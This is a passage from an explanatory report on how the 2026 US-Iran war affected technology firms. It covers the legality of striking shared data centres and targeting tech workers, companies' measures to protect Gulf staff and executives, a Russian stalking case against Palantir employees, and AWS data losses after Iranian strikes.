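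The attacker only has to consider effects it can foresee, and it may not know which hospitals use the data centre. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack would cause. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) adds that if the data centre runs water or desalination systems, attacking it may also violate the separate protection for things that civilians need to survive.

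### Disputes over shared buildings and data

In this example, lawyers disagree about whether the proportionality assessment must include damage to the machines that serve the other 499 customers. The United States and Israel say it need not, because they treat an indivisible building and its contents as a single military objective. The Red Cross says it must. Under both views, the attacker has to count harm to people inside the building. Iran would find it easier to justify a strike on a shared data centre under the American and Israeli view than under the Red Cross's.

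Just Security's primer supports a minority view that if an attacker can identify and hit only the part of a building in military use, the rest remains civilian. This would make little difference for most data centres, because a fire in one room, or the water used to put it out, can ruin equipment in another.

Moffet and Travers argue for a stricter rule. Because a bomb cannot separate military servers from civilian ones, they say, attacking a mixed data centre may be indiscriminate and therefore illegal regardless of the military advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the prevailing view that the whole building is a military objective and therefore a lawful target. Even under that view, an attack that cuts off a city's hospitals could be illegal because the harm is excessive.

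The law is also unsettled on whether data is an object. If it is, deliberately deleting a company's civilian records is an illegal attack, and an attacker must count records lost as a side effect of another strike. UNIDIR raises the possibility that military data could then be a target in its own right. If data is not an object, only the machines and the physical consequences of losing the data matter. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took the second view because data is intangible.

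The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and interprets the law of war. Its *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) lists damage to civilian data among the serious harms of cyber operations and asks states to discuss what limits the law sets on damage that is not physical. The question already matters in practice, because AWS could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. On the narrow view, which counts only physical harm, an attacker would have to consider the wrecked servers but not the lost data, unless losing it caused physical harm.

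### What lawyers concluded about the 2026 strikes

Moffet and Travers called Iran's March attacks on Amazon buildings "likely war crimes" because they found no indication that anyone was using the buildings for military AI. They lacked the information to call the American and Israeli bombing of data centres in Tehran on 5 March a war crime, but thought it also risked being indiscriminate.

Klonowska and Schmitt thought there was too little public information for a final judgment on the Amazon strikes, but they found reasons to doubt Iran's claim. The Pentagon generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt thought that if the military did use the Gulf sites, it was more likely to be running AI there than storing data, because a nearby data centre responds faster.

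The two pairs of scholars disagree mostly about how much the lack of evidence proves. They agree that the strikes were illegal if no military was using the buildings or about to use them. The March strikes look unlawful on the public record, since an attacker must presume a building is civilian and Iran has not shown what was running in them. Iran's explanation for the July attack on Amazon in Bahrain has the same weakness, because it was a claim about the company rather than the building.

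SMEX, a digital rights group in the region, went further and said data centres should not be considered lawful targets. This is too broad as a description of current law. Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a data centre used solely or mainly for military purposes is a lawful target, and Microsoft has cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia that only the Pentagon can use. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) also accepts that commercial data centres supporting military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

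On 6 April, days after the IRGC's list came out, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric condemned "deliberate threats" against civilian targets in the war without naming any side, according to AFP's *Red Cross chief condemns 'deliberate threats' against civilians in Mideast war* (2026). In its July paper, the ICRC warned that companies serving armed forces face "a real risk" that a warring party will regard their sites and employees as military objectives.

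### Three workers

Technology company employees are civilians. They lose protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC sets three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
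- **Link to the conflict:** the act is designed to support one side by harming the other.

A cloud engineer who keeps the servers running for all 500 customers does not meet the second condition. The work helps the army only indirectly, which is also how the guidance treats supplying it with electricity or fuel. The engineer may not even know that the army is a customer. The law forbids deliberately attacking the engineer, at work or at home.

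Data centre staff can still die in a lawful attack on the building, but the attacker has to count their likely deaths when judging proportionality. The ICRC gives the similar example of a civilian driving ammunition from a factory to a port. The driver's likely death counts in the same way, because the truck is a military objective but the driver is not.

A salesperson who persuades a defence ministry to buy the cloud service is even further from the fighting and stays protected, whatever the size of the contract. The army may need the service badly, but even an indispensable contribution can be indirect. The guidance applies the same reasoning to people who finance or manufacture weapons.

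The third worker is an engineer tuning a targeting system during a campaign. Every evening, officers send the engineer a list of launchers that the system missed, and the engineer adjusts the system before the next morning's strikes. The harm is clearly military, and the work is designed to help one side against the other. Direct causation is harder to establish. Under the guidance, identifying targets and analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces count as direct participation, but designing weapons normally does not. Tuning the system for particular strikes is closer to the first two, so the engineer has probably lost protection from attack while doing it.

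On a strict reading, the engineer would have to contribute to a particular, already planned operation. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral researcher at Newcastle University, takes a somewhat broader view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). She argues that operating Palantir's software within an ongoing campaign may be enough, even if the engineer does not know which strikes will follow. She still concludes that most Palantir employees are protected from attack, including those who build its general AI systems.

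Schmitt's proposed test depends on how critical a person's work is to the use of force. He used it to argue that the Iranian nuclear scientists Israel targeted in 2025 might have been lawful targets. Under this test, researchers who build an important military AI model could also be lawful targets, even if they never work on an operation. Keskin Kalyon warns that states could use the test to justify killing almost any valuable specialist. The ICRC's approach protects many more people, but some of the experts it consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

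An engineer could participate directly in hostilities from an office in another country, as a drone operator does from far outside the battlefield. But an attack in a country outside the war would need its own justification under the UN Charter. Civilians regain their protection when their participation ends, so having once worked on a targeting system does not make someone a permanent target. An enemy may find it very hard to tell when that work has stopped, or to distinguish the engineer from colleagues.

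### Host states that say they are not at war

*The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin, 2026) reports that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait said they were not parties to the war and would not let anyone use their territory to attack Iran. All three host American forces. Iran told the UN that it was acting in self-defence, and its officials said any territory or airspace used to support the aggressors was a legitimate target.

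According to *Gulf States and Iran* (Redaelli and Bultrini, 2026), what Iran may legally do depends on how the bases are used. If American forces use a base for support but launch no attacks from it, the host may be responsible for assisting an illegal war. Iran could then demand compensation or suspend some of its obligations to the host, but could not bomb it. If American forces launch attacks from the base, Iran has a strong argument for striking the base. Attacking other infrastructure in the country would require a "much more demanding assessment", they write. If the host's own forces help plan or carry out attacks, the host can become a party to the war. Iran could then attack military objectives there more widely, but a data centre would still have to meet the two-part test.

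This analysis treats the American and Israeli campaign as illegal. The United States justifies the campaign as anticipatory self-defence against Iran's nuclear programme. If that were correct, Iran would have no right of self-defence against it.

Lottaz argues in *Gulf Limbo* that the Gulf states became co-belligerents by hosting bases from which the United States launched strikes. Under Hague Convention V, a neutral state must not let a warring country use even a base built before the war for military purposes, so the Gulf states' claim to strict neutrality is weak. But losing neutrality does not automatically make a state a party to a war. In 2022, an expert mission for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that Belarus had not become a party to the war in Ukraine merely by letting Russia invade from its territory.

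This dispute has limited bearing on the data centres. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that Iran began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain when it bombed targets there that were not American military facilities, so the law of war applied to those attacks even if the two states did not want to join the war.

The UN Security Council backed the Gulf states on 11 March, adopting Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions. The Council found that Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan broke international law, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026). It also deplored the deliberate targeting of "critical civilian infrastructure", but this wording is too general to determine the status of any particular data centre.

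### The duty to keep military and civilian work apart

States at war must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from the effects of enemy attacks. For cloud computing, the safest option is to keep military work out of shared data centres. Klonowska and Schmitt write that South Korea built a separate defence data centre, and that civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked it in 2017. An army that needs a commercial provider can use separate buildings, or the portable data centres that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it has to share, it can at least avoid buildings that also serve hospitals and banks.

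Providers often host customers on the same machines and separate them with passwords and software. This may keep the army's files secret, but it does not protect the civilian servers from a bomb. Moffet and Travers think states should physically separate military and civilian systems, just as they should not put a munitions factory in a residential area.

The word "feasible" weakens the duty considerably. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it capabilities it could not get from state-owned data centres alone. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, say physical separation may not be practical for many companies, especially when a government buys the same commercial service as everyone else. The duty falls on states, and UNIDIR notes that states and companies have yet to agree on who should do what. If an army fails to separate its work, its enemy must still follow the rules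 on proportionality and precautions.

Separation also makes the military site a clearer target and puts its staff in more danger. Amazon keeps the locations of its Pentagon-only regions secret, which helps protect them. But an enemy that knows such a site exists and cannot find it may suspect the provider's civilian buildings.

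## Protecting staff and executives

More than 1,000 people who had come to Dubai for a Google sales conference were stuck there when the war began on 28 February 2026. The conference had ended the day before, and some employees had stayed for the weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google's rush to get 1,000 of its people out of Dubai*. Many had brought their families.

Google and other companies in the region had to locate their staff, decide whether to close offices, and get visitors home. These steps protect staff by moving them away from places an enemy may hit, but they don't protect an employee in California from someone who follows them home.

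### Finding people

A company can locate its staff by comparing its employee list with travel bookings and office door-pass records, then asking everyone who might be in danger to confirm that they are safe. This reduces the chance of overlooking someone and shows who needs help first. By Tuesday 3 March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could tell staff that all affected employees and their immediate families were safe. Nvidia has about 6,000 employees in Israel alone, according to *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily close Dubai offices, Google employees stranded amid US-Iran war* by Kolodny, Elias and Palmer.

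The records can miss visitors who change their plans and contractors employed by another company. They are also of limited use without an emergency plan. Several people told The Wall Street Journal that in the days before the war their employers had sent them nothing about the risk or what would happen if fighting started. A list of where every employee lives would also be very useful to a spy, so the company has to guard it closely.

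### Closing offices

Most of the companies in the table closed their Gulf offices or told staff to stay away from them. The table draws on Kolodny and colleagues, as well as Rambler's *Техногиганты закрывают офисы на Ближнем Востоке из-за эскалации конфликта* for Apple, Kalak's *Amazon shuts UAE data center following drone attacks* for Amazon's warehouse, and News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* for Intel.

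| Company | When | What it did for staff in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | From 28 February | Closed its UAE offices and five shops |
| Nvidia | Early March | Closed its Dubai offices temporarily and had employees work remotely |
| Amazon | Early March | Told all corporate employees in the Middle East to work remotely, closed its Abu Dhabi warehouse and suspended deliveries |
| Snap | Early March | Asked staff at its four Middle East offices to work remotely until further notice |
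| Google | Early March | Helped stranded visitors leave and told staff to follow local authorities' guidance |
| Intel | After the threat of 31 March | Said it was taking steps to "safeguard and support" its workers, without details |

Rambler, citing the broadcaster CNBC, also says that Google suspended work at its offices. The CNBC article by Kolodny and colleagues doesn't say so.

Emptying an office protects people from a direct hit on the building, but they may not be safer at home. They probably are if the enemy is aiming at offices, but this is less certain when debris from intercepted missiles is falling across a whole city. Staff who pack parcels or repair damaged data centres also can't do that work from home.

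Google, Amazon and Snap told staff to follow the local authorities' advice. The Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE government had issued no warning before the war and sounded no alerts when the fighting started, so staff there had little advice to follow in the first hours. The alerts were working by the end of that week.

Companies closed their offices in waves. Around the time Tasnim published its list of technology sites in March, a drone fell near Dubai's airport and several firms in the city's financial centre evacuated their offices. Employees at two of them told EnterpriseAM they were to work remotely until the end of the week.

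After the IRGC threatened the 18 companies on 31 March, some Western and Saudi firms in Riyadh told their staff to work from home. Reuters' *Some firms in Saudi extend work from home ahead of Iran ultimatum* reports that they extended the advice on 6 and 7 April, as an American deadline for Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz approached. Reuters did not identify the firms. Microsoft and Apple have offices in the business districts concerned, but so do American banks and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Even a firm that had not been threatened had good reason to keep its staff at home if it shared a building with one of the 18. Iran is not known to have hit any of these offices, but its threat disrupted work in Riyadh for about a week.

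Companies outside the technology industry also evacuate offices and have staff work remotely when threatened. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, evacuated its headquarters in October and ordered staff to work remotely during attacks by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Aramco evacuates headquarters amid escalating Houthi attacks*.

### Evacuation and travel limits

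Companies tend to need evacuation just when it is hardest to arrange. On Monday 2 March, the US State Department told Americans to "depart now" from countries across the Middle East on commercial transport. But airlines cancelled more than 11,000 flights in the region in the first days of the war, Kolodny and colleagues reported. On Tuesday, the department said it was working to secure military aircraft and charter flights.

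Google got most of its visitors out fairly quickly, and by Tuesday only dozens of employees were still stranded in Dubai. Some travellers from other organisations drove to Oman. An unnamed corporate client hired the charter company Elevate Aviation to evacuate about 1,000 staff and relatives, and Elevate also used an airport in Oman.

Evacuation can itself be dangerous. Drone attacks helped close the UAE's main airports, where evacuees would have to gather. Governments also give priority to their own citizens, and even they may have to wait. By Thursday 5 March, France had evacuated 750 people from the region and 5,000 more were waiting. A company whose Dubai office employs people from a dozen countries can't rely on any one embassy. It needs to arrange its own vehicles, aircraft and visas, preferably before a war starts.

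Limiting travel is much cheaper, since staff who aren't in Dubai don't need to be flown out, but companies have to do it early. Google would have had to cancel or move a large annual conference before Iran fired anything at Dubai, and if war had not followed, that would have looked like an expensive mistake. Stopping large gatherings and optional trips first keeps the cost of a false alarm down.

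Travel limits can also protect staff by keeping them out of countries where police might arrest them to put pressure on the company, but they don't protect employees who live in those countries.

### Attacks and threats by individuals

After the IRGC's threat of 31 March, technology companies tightened security at offices around the world, including in the United States, according to Semafor's *Jittery tech firms boost security on Iran threats* (2026). Its source was HiveWatch, which sells security monitoring software.

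Guards and cameras are no help against missiles, but they can stop a person who comes to the door. In 2026 the publicised incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly involved private individuals:

- On 10 April a man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Federal prosecutors say that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, according to U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*. He has pleaded not guilty.
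- On 15 April a man followed an employee through the door of Anthropic's San Francisco office. He told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Police made no arrest.
- Also in April, someone who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted threats to harm employees' children, as punishment for what he said was the theft of his work. He said he had no real wish to hurt anyone.
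- In June a customer in Oklahoma who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to Anthropic's office with a pistol.
- In August a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police and banned his account. He later said that he had been joking.

None of these cases has a known link to Iran or any other state. The details come mostly from police records that The Wall Street Journal obtained and from *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026).

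The security company Liferaft found that online threats against AI executives and data centres increased sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. The Journal linked the increase to Americans' growing hostility to AI, over jobs and energy prices for example. The war with Iran began and Iran published its lists during the same period, but Liferaft's total doesn't show how many of the threats were related to Iran.

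### Logos, guards and contractors

A simple precaution against hostile strangers is to be harder to recognise as an employee. Nabih Numair, who has long worked in security in Silicon Valley, told The Wall Street Journal that AI companies increasingly discourage ordinary employees from wearing the company's logo, particularly in unfamiliar areas. Taking off an office badge when leaving work serves the same purpose and also hides the employee's name. Neither step hides where someone works from a person who has watched them leave the office.

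Anthropic has had security staff on duty around the clock since 2024. It also monitors people whose behaviour it finds worrying for signs that they are becoming more dangerous, and it was already monitoring several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. This monitoring can work for an angry customer who writes repeatedly, but it would probably miss someone hired by a foreign intelligence service, who has no reason to send a threat first.

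Home security, such as cameras and guards, protects against intruders and people with firebombs, but companies can afford it for only a few people. Anthropic spent $2.75 million on Dario Amodei's security in 2025. At that rate, protecting 1,000 employees would cost $2.75 billion a year. One of the threats in April was against the children of ordinary employees, whose families don't normally have bodyguards.

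Technology executives usually ask for guards who don't stand out. Some also avoid talking about AI in public. But after the attack on his home, Altman posted a photograph of his husband and baby, hoping to deter the next attacker.

A strike can also leave offices without guards. In August Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because it feared the guards would strike. The guards work for a contractor, Allied Universal, which had warned of a possible walkout, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. Their union said it had called no strike vote and had not threatened to strike on those days. It had been negotiating with Allied Universal and other security firms since about April over pay, health care and training.

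Anthropic's offices depended on the result of those talks, but the company was not a party to them and could not settle the dispute. Sending people home was easy because staff had to be in the office only about a quarter of the time. Nvidia had given its Dubai employees a similar instruction in March because of Iranian missiles and drones, so an order to work from home is poor evidence of what a company fears.

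### What companies spend on protecting their leaders

Anthropic disclosed its spending on executive protection in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It reported spending $2.75 million on Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his base salary of $654,167, and $1.29 million on his sister Daniela, the company's president. Lin compared these figures with Meta's, and the Journal collected the figures for the other companies.

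| Company | Who is covered | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg and his family | About $22.5 million |
| Oracle | Executives, mostly Larry Ellison's home security | $5.6 million |
| Salesforce | Executives | About $4 million |
| Palantir | Executives | Nearly $3 million |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | $2.75 million |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | $1.29 million |

The figures are not quite comparable. Meta's figure includes $8.5 million in direct costs and a $14 million allowance for Zuckerberg and his family. Private flights would bring it to $25.1 million. Anthropic's figure excludes $97,055 for private flights that the company said Dario Amodei's security programme required.

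Palantir's security spending rose by 150 percent in 2025 and Oracle's by 85.5 percent. All of this spending came before the 2026 war with Iran and before the IRGC or Tasnim published a list, so it cannot have been a response to either. Anthropic's board approved enhanced protection for the Amodeis in 2025, citing security studies, more media attention and "heightened security concerns" connected with the business. The company didn't disclose its 2024 spending, so outsiders can't tell how much its costs rose.

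The killing of a UnitedHealthcare executive in December 2024 is a more likely influence, though probably not the only one. HiveWatch told Semafor that its business picked up after that shooting and again after a gunman attacked a Manhattan office building in 2025. The trend also predates both attacks. Among technology companies in the S&P 500, the share that disclosed spending on executive protection rose from 26.8 percent in 2021 to 38.1 percent in 2025.

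Some of the spending may still have been a response to states other than Iran. Palantir's work for Ukraine had given Russia a reason to be interested in its people, and Oracle referred to "specific threats" without identifying who made them. The figures for 2026 will be hard to interpret too, because Iran's threats and the attack on Altman's home came within the same few weeks. Readers could tell what prompted the spending only if companies explained which threats it was meant to address, and that information would also help the people the companies are trying to protect themselves from.

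### The stalking of Palantir's employees

On 17 November 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, over what prosecutors describe as a Russian operation against a Silicon Valley company. The court papers don't name the company, but a person familiar with the investigation told Reuters that it was Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Palantir also fits the description of the company as a large defence technology firm whose software Ukraine uses in the war.

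D'iu told the FBI that his contacts had recruited him through Telegram. He flew from Istanbul to Mexico City on 7 June with a ticket one of them gave him, and someone in Mexico helped him enter the United States. The FBI found no official record of his entry. His phone first showed up in Texas on 31 July, and from 19 August it was often near Palantir's office in Palo Alto, California. These details are from the FBI's sworn statement, which Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence* describes.

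His handlers wanted information about the company. Prosecutors say he photographed employees' laptop screens while they worked in cafés. He also left his own laptop near the office so that the handlers could connect to it remotely and try to collect data from employees within range. The court papers do not show whether they obtained any.

The handlers also sent him profiles of particular employees, including one executive, with their home addresses, relatives, careers and "strengths and weaknesses", according to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026). They told him to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived at four addresses, all of which investigators linked to Palantir employees. The notes on weaknesses would help someone recruit or blackmail an employee, though prosecutors have not said that this was the plan.

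On 2 September a car followed an employee after she left work. The next day D'iu followed another employee for nearly 30 miles towards San Francisco. She took back roads and turned into a supermarket car park, but he stayed behind her and drove through a red light, according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. She called the police, who told her to drive to a police station, and he gave up when she reached a patrol car.

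She had noted part of the registration number. Palantir's security footage showed a matching car outside the office on that day and the two days before, and the police traced it to a rental in D'iu's name. When they phoned him on 4 September, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date.

The operation continued after that call. D'iu changed his car and phone number and left for Reno, Nevada, on his handlers' instructions. FBI agents saw him return to the San Francisco area on 22 September. That month they intercepted two parcels from Kyrgyzstan containing a forged California identity card and a stolen American passport with his photograph. On 8 October agents searched his belongings and found about $18,000 in cash and a notebook with ten addresses. He said he had been paid $15,000 on three occasions. CBS News wrote that all ten addresses belonged to employees, but the FBI had confirmed only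 that at least five did.

The FBI arrested him on 30 October, eight weeks after the chase. He is charged with conspiring to act as a foreign agent, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The Justice Department puts the maximum sentence at 21 years, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026), but CBS News put it at 16. He pleaded not guilty on 24 November and remains in custody. His next hearing is due on 17 December.

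The case for Russian state involvement is good but mostly indirect. D'iu's contacts told him he was working for "the motherland" and that the company was supplying Ukraine. The FBI agent leading the investigation thought the way the contacts recruited and directed him matched the methods of Russian intelligence services and their intermediaries. The money and forged documents also suggest an organisation with resources. But prosecutors have not publicly named a Russian service, and to convict him of acting as a foreign agent they must prove that he agreed to work under a foreign government's direction or control.

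D'iu must have looked like an ordinary stalker to the employee in the car, and his story about a date was meant to give that impression. Measures designed for threats from private individuals worked here because the alleged state agent was also one man in a car. The employee recognised the danger and went to the police, and the company had kept its footage. Someone might have spotted the car earlier, since another employee had been followed the evening before. Companies can make early detection more likely by asking staff to report even minor incidents at once and comparing the reports.

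A person familiar with Palantir's thinking told Reuters that the attempted breach had failed and would not change the company's support for Ukraine. The person thought Palantir was probably not the only target.

### Published addresses

Companies can search for their employees' home addresses online and ask websites to remove them. This helps most against strangers who rely on a search engine. The document that the Texas man was allegedly carrying in April listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. D'iu had searched online for employees' addresses.

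Removal is rarely complete, because copies survive elsewhere and relatives may post the same details. A state can also buy or steal records that were never public. D'iu's handlers already had the right addresses but still sent someone to check them. Uncertainty about where a person lives therefore exposes even a state to some risk, since an agent who knocks on a door may be seen or filmed.

### Employees who cannot leave

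Google said most of its employees affected by the war in March were based in the region. Many of them could not realistically leave. Local citizens may have parents to look after, and a foreigner's right to live in the Gulf often depends on their job. Six months into the war, most foreign workers in the Gulf had stayed, according to Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026).

A company can keep paying people while their workplace is closed and rent temporary housing for those who live close to a likely target. It can also make sure everyone gets official alerts and knows where to shelter. Cleaners, guards and other contract workers are easy to leave out, because a different employer decides whether they are paid. A company may also end its help too early, when the fighting has only paused.

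Local employees are also the easiest for a hostile host government to reach. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join, a danger that vetting applicants cannot remove. Hiding people doesn't work well against such a government either. When Google moved its Moscow executive to a hotel under an assumed name in 2021, the agents found her there.

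A company can arrange its systems so that nobody in the country can remove an app or hand over a user's data, which makes threatening local employees less effective. Agents may still threaten them, though, because any employee can pass a demand on to the company, which is what the agents in Moscow wanted the executive to do at Google.

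## Protecting data centres from attack

Data centres can't be evacuated like offices, so cloud providers relied on redundancy, which means keeping spare copies of data and services in other buildings. Iran's attacks on Amazon in March and April 2026 knocked out more buildings than this redundancy could cover. *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026) quotes Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that the industry had focused largely on preventing cyberattacks, not drone or missile attacks.

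### Why a second zone was not enough

AWS places a region's availability zones up to 100 kilometres apart so that a single accident or natural disaster should not affect two of them, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. The document's list of such events does not include war, and a military campaign can easily span that distance. AWS can't place the zones much farther apart, because it copies data between them within a few milliseconds and distance adds delay.

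A second zone is valuable only if the two zones are unlikely to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each zone has a 1 percent chance of a disastrous failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1% × 1%, or 0.01 percent.

Now suppose the only danger is an enemy campaign, which has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year. If it happens, each zone has a 50 percent chance of a disastrous hit. The yearly risk to each zone is still 1 percent (2% × 50%), but the chance of losing both is 0.5 percent (2% × 50% × 50%).

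| Illustrative yearly chance of losing | Independent failures | One campaign |
|---|---|---|
| One particular zone | 1% | 1% |
| Two particular zones | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| All three zones of a region | 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.25% (1 in 400) |

If the chance of a campaign is q, losing two zones is 1/q times as likely as it would be if they failed independently, even though each zone is no riskier than before. Here q is 2 percent, which makes losing both 50 times as likely. The rarer war seems, the bigger the mistake of treating the zones as independent. That mistake was easy to make in the Gulf states because they had a reputation for being very safe.

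AWS's main storage service, S3, also depends on zones. It normally keeps each file in at least three of them and should survive the loss of any one, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*. AWS designs S3 to preserve 99.999999999 percent of files in a given year, so a customer with ten million files should expect to lose one every 10,000 years. This target assumes that S3 loses no more than one zone.

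Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region were down after 1 March. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they relied on the damaged zones, according to AWS updates reproduced in *Major Service Disruption* (2026), a customer notice from the data security company Securiti. By 3 March customers could save new files and read them back, but AWS could not fully restore access to older files without repairing the damaged sites.

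### The data Amazon could not recover

On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not restore anything they had kept only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three UAE availability zones (AZs). The damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", it said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. By then AWS counted all three UAE zones as affected, and it was still trying to recover data in the other two.

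The outcomes in the two countries differed because they lost different numbers of zones. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. Even customers who had paid to spread their data across zones lost access to it. In the UAE, the permanent loss covers data that customers had kept in a single zone.

AWS said most customers had already moved or had backups elsewhere, but an unknown number lost data permanently. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* reports that AWS said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

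Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again in July. Satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres there that month, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah. This attack probably didn't cause the data loss, because MongoDB had already told its customers on 6 May that there was no way to recover data held only in Bahrain.

Salesforce, a business software company, had two data centres in the UAE for backup and recovery, both through Amazon. On the day of AWS's announcement, Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, said at the company's annual conference that "both of those data centers were destroyed" on the first day of the war. Salesforce recovered what it could and opened a backup site outside the country, according to *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026).

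Benioff's account is slightly imprecise. The drones hit Amazon on the second day of the war, and AWS has described two damaged facilities in the UAE, one of them in a zone it still hopes to recover. He very likely meant these buildings. Still, Salesforce had put two backup sites in the same country and lost both in a single attack.

### Copies in another country

Keeping a copy in another country is the most reliable defence against losing data. MongoDB told customers on 2 March that those who had spread their databases over several regions might see little or no effect from the attacks. In an invented example, a company with data in two Gulf zones has a 0.5 percent chance of losing both in a year. If it adds a copy in Europe with an independent 1 percent risk of loss, the chance of losing all three falls to 0.005 percent, or one year in 20,000.

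A company that moves its service to another country needs one outside the same war. Kong moved its Middle East service from the UAE to Bahrain on 2 March and had almost everything working again by the next morning. A month later it lost the Bahrain region too, and advised customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States. After the first move, some of Kong's internet addresses still led to the failed UAE region, which Kong discovered on 5 March. Companies usually find such errors by rehearsing a move beforehand.

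Storing a copy of the data is fairly cheap, but restarting a service from it takes time. A second set of computers that can take over at once costs far more. Copies on another continent also tend to lag slightly behind the original, so a bank could lose the last few seconds of transactions if the original is destroyed.

The law can be a bigger obstacle to moving data abroad than the cost. The UAE generally requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country, though it let some of them move data abroad after the attacks, according to The Wall Street Journal. One way around this problem is a "digital embassy", in which a government stores its data in a friendly country that agrees to treat the data as if it were still under the first country's law. Oracle is now offering such arrangements in the Gulf (Nagraj, 2026, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*).

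An AI lab can protect its model weights by keeping copies elsewhere, but it can't keep 100,000 spare chips. Losing a large data centre could therefore limit its ability to run models or train new ones for a long time.

### Moving before the next attack

AWS customers in Bahrain had some time to move their work. On the morning of 2 March, AWS advised them to use the region's other zones. That night it suggested backing up data outside Bahrain, and by the evening of 3 March it "strongly" recommended moving work out of the Middle East, according to the copy of its updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The second Bahrain zone did not fail until April, Reuters reported.

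Some customers had less time to move their data. MongoDB reported on 26 March that customers could no longer change their Bahrain databases, and on 1 April that the databases had stopped working and could not be moved. Its customers therefore had a little over three weeks, and those who waited to see whether the fighting would die down may have lost their data.

After the drones struck the UAE, it was hard for customers to move their data out. AWS admitted on 4 March that its tools for copying data elsewhere were impaired, and it made repairing them a priority. It also stopped automatically deleting old backups so that customers would not lose copies they needed.

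The best time to move services abroad is before the first attack, but the move is hardest to justify then because it takes engineers weeks, slows the service for local users, and is wasted if no war follows. A sensible compromise is to copy the most important data abroad when tension rises and to move the services themselves only after a strike or a very specific threat. Copying the data is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely.

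### The UAE's new plan for its AI campus

The UAE is considering several physical defences for its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which includes Stargate UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (11 September 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter.

**Dispersal.** The original plan put everything on one site. The first gigawatt will probably stay there, with some added protection from air attack, and the rest will probably be spread across several places around the country. The buildings and servers cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, according to an estimate in the Wall Street Journal, so the full five-gigawatt campus would have concentrated at least $250 billion in one place. With five sites of one gigawatt each, a successful attack on one site could destroy at most a fifth of that.

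Dispersal, however, makes it harder to run all the chips as one supercomputer and requires very fast links between the sites, according to KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA*. This is a serious drawback for training a large model, because the chips exchange results constantly. It matters much less for answering users' questions, since each answer needs only a few chips.

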